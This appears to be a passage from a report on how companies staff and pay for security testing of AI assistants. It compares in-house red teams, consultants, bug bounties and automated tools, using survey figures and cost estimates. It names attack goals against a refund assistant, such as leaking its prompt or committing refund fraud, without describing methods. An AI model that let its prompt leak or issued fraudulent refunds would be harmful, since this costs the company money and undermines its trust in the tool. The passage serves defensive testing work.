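In a SANS Institute (2026) survey of 536 practitioners, 73% said AI had changed their team's training requirements, up from 51% in 2025. SANS links the change to people taking on AI oversight and integration, so the training may be largely about using AI for security. A team could spend its whole training budget on learning to check an AI tool's alerts and still not know how to attack a refund assistant. SANS sells courses, including one on penetration testing of AI systems, and 14 companies sponsored the survey.

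Staff shortages are an older problem. Security Boulevard's *Survey Sees Drop in Cybersecurity Spending Growth Rates* reports that only 11% of 587 CISOs in the 2025 IANS survey considered their teams adequately staffed. That figure may overstate the shortage, since few managers in any field would say they have enough people, and IANS ran the survey with an executive search firm. The red team in Ren and colleagues' study, which consisted of four part-time interns, shows that headcount doesn't guarantee skill.

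### Outside testers and tools

A company that lacks people or skills can buy help. The main options differ in cost, independence and how long the testing continues:

| Option | Cost | Independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Salaries, even in quiet months | Weak if their manager has a launch date to meet | Strong, because they know why each test exists |
| Consultants | A fee for each test | Fairly strong, but the client sets the scope and decides whether to hire them again | Ends with the contract |
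| Bug bounty | A reward for each valid flaw, fees, and staff time to check reports | Strong, because researchers choose how to attack | All year, but uneven |
| Automated tools | Licenses, model usage and staff time to read results | Depends on who chooses the attacks | Strong, because they can run after every change |

Consultants are too expensive to test every change. Pentera's respondents had an average penetration testing budget of about $300,000 a year, which has to cover all their systems. If a company spent all of that on its twelve AI systems and changed each one twice a month, it would have about $1,040 per change. If it changed each system 20 times a month, it would have about $104 per change, which wouldn't pay for a consultant to read the new prompt carefully. Hiring consultants makes more sense before a first launch, or when an assistant gets a new power such as issuing refunds.

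Insurers may push companies towards occasional tests. In Pentera's survey, 44% of respondents said their cyber insurer requires proof of penetration testing for AI. (Pentera also presents this as 44% of insurers, but it surveyed insurers' customers, so the figure can't be used that way.) A consultant's report is convenient proof, but it soon goes out of date if the system keeps changing.

With a bug bounty, a company pays outside researchers only for the flaws they find, which suits rare flaws that a small team would miss. But the rewards affect which flaws researchers look for. If the retailer pays $500 for either a leaked prompt or a working refund fraud, it will probably get a lot of leaked prompts. It would also have to give researchers a test copy of the assistant, and employees would have to read every report, including those that describe a rude reply rather than a security flaw.

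Stephens reports that 54% of security leaders in HackerOne's survey plan to start using external AI testing within 12 months. HackerOne sells such testing, and stating a plan doesn't commit a respondent to carrying it out. HiddenLayer found that 34% of organizations work with outside partners on AI threat detection, a different service that involves watching for attacks.

A consultant can write good attack cases, but an employee of the retailer has to maintain the test suite, because the consultant won't hear about changes such as the refund limit going from $50 to $200. The contract should require the consultant to deliver each attack in a form the retailer can rerun, along with the expected behavior and the number of attempts and successes. If the retailer gets only a written report, it may have to pay for the same work again after the next model update.

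Outsiders can also suggest fixes, but the product team has to change the refund tool and make sure that honest customers can still use it. The company also has to decide for itself whether to accept the remaining risk, because a consultant doesn't bear the losses from false promises and may want to please the client. If consultants wrote half of the new tests for the company with twelve systems, its staff would still have 168 of the 264 monthly hours of work, enough to keep one person busy full time and another for about a third of the month.
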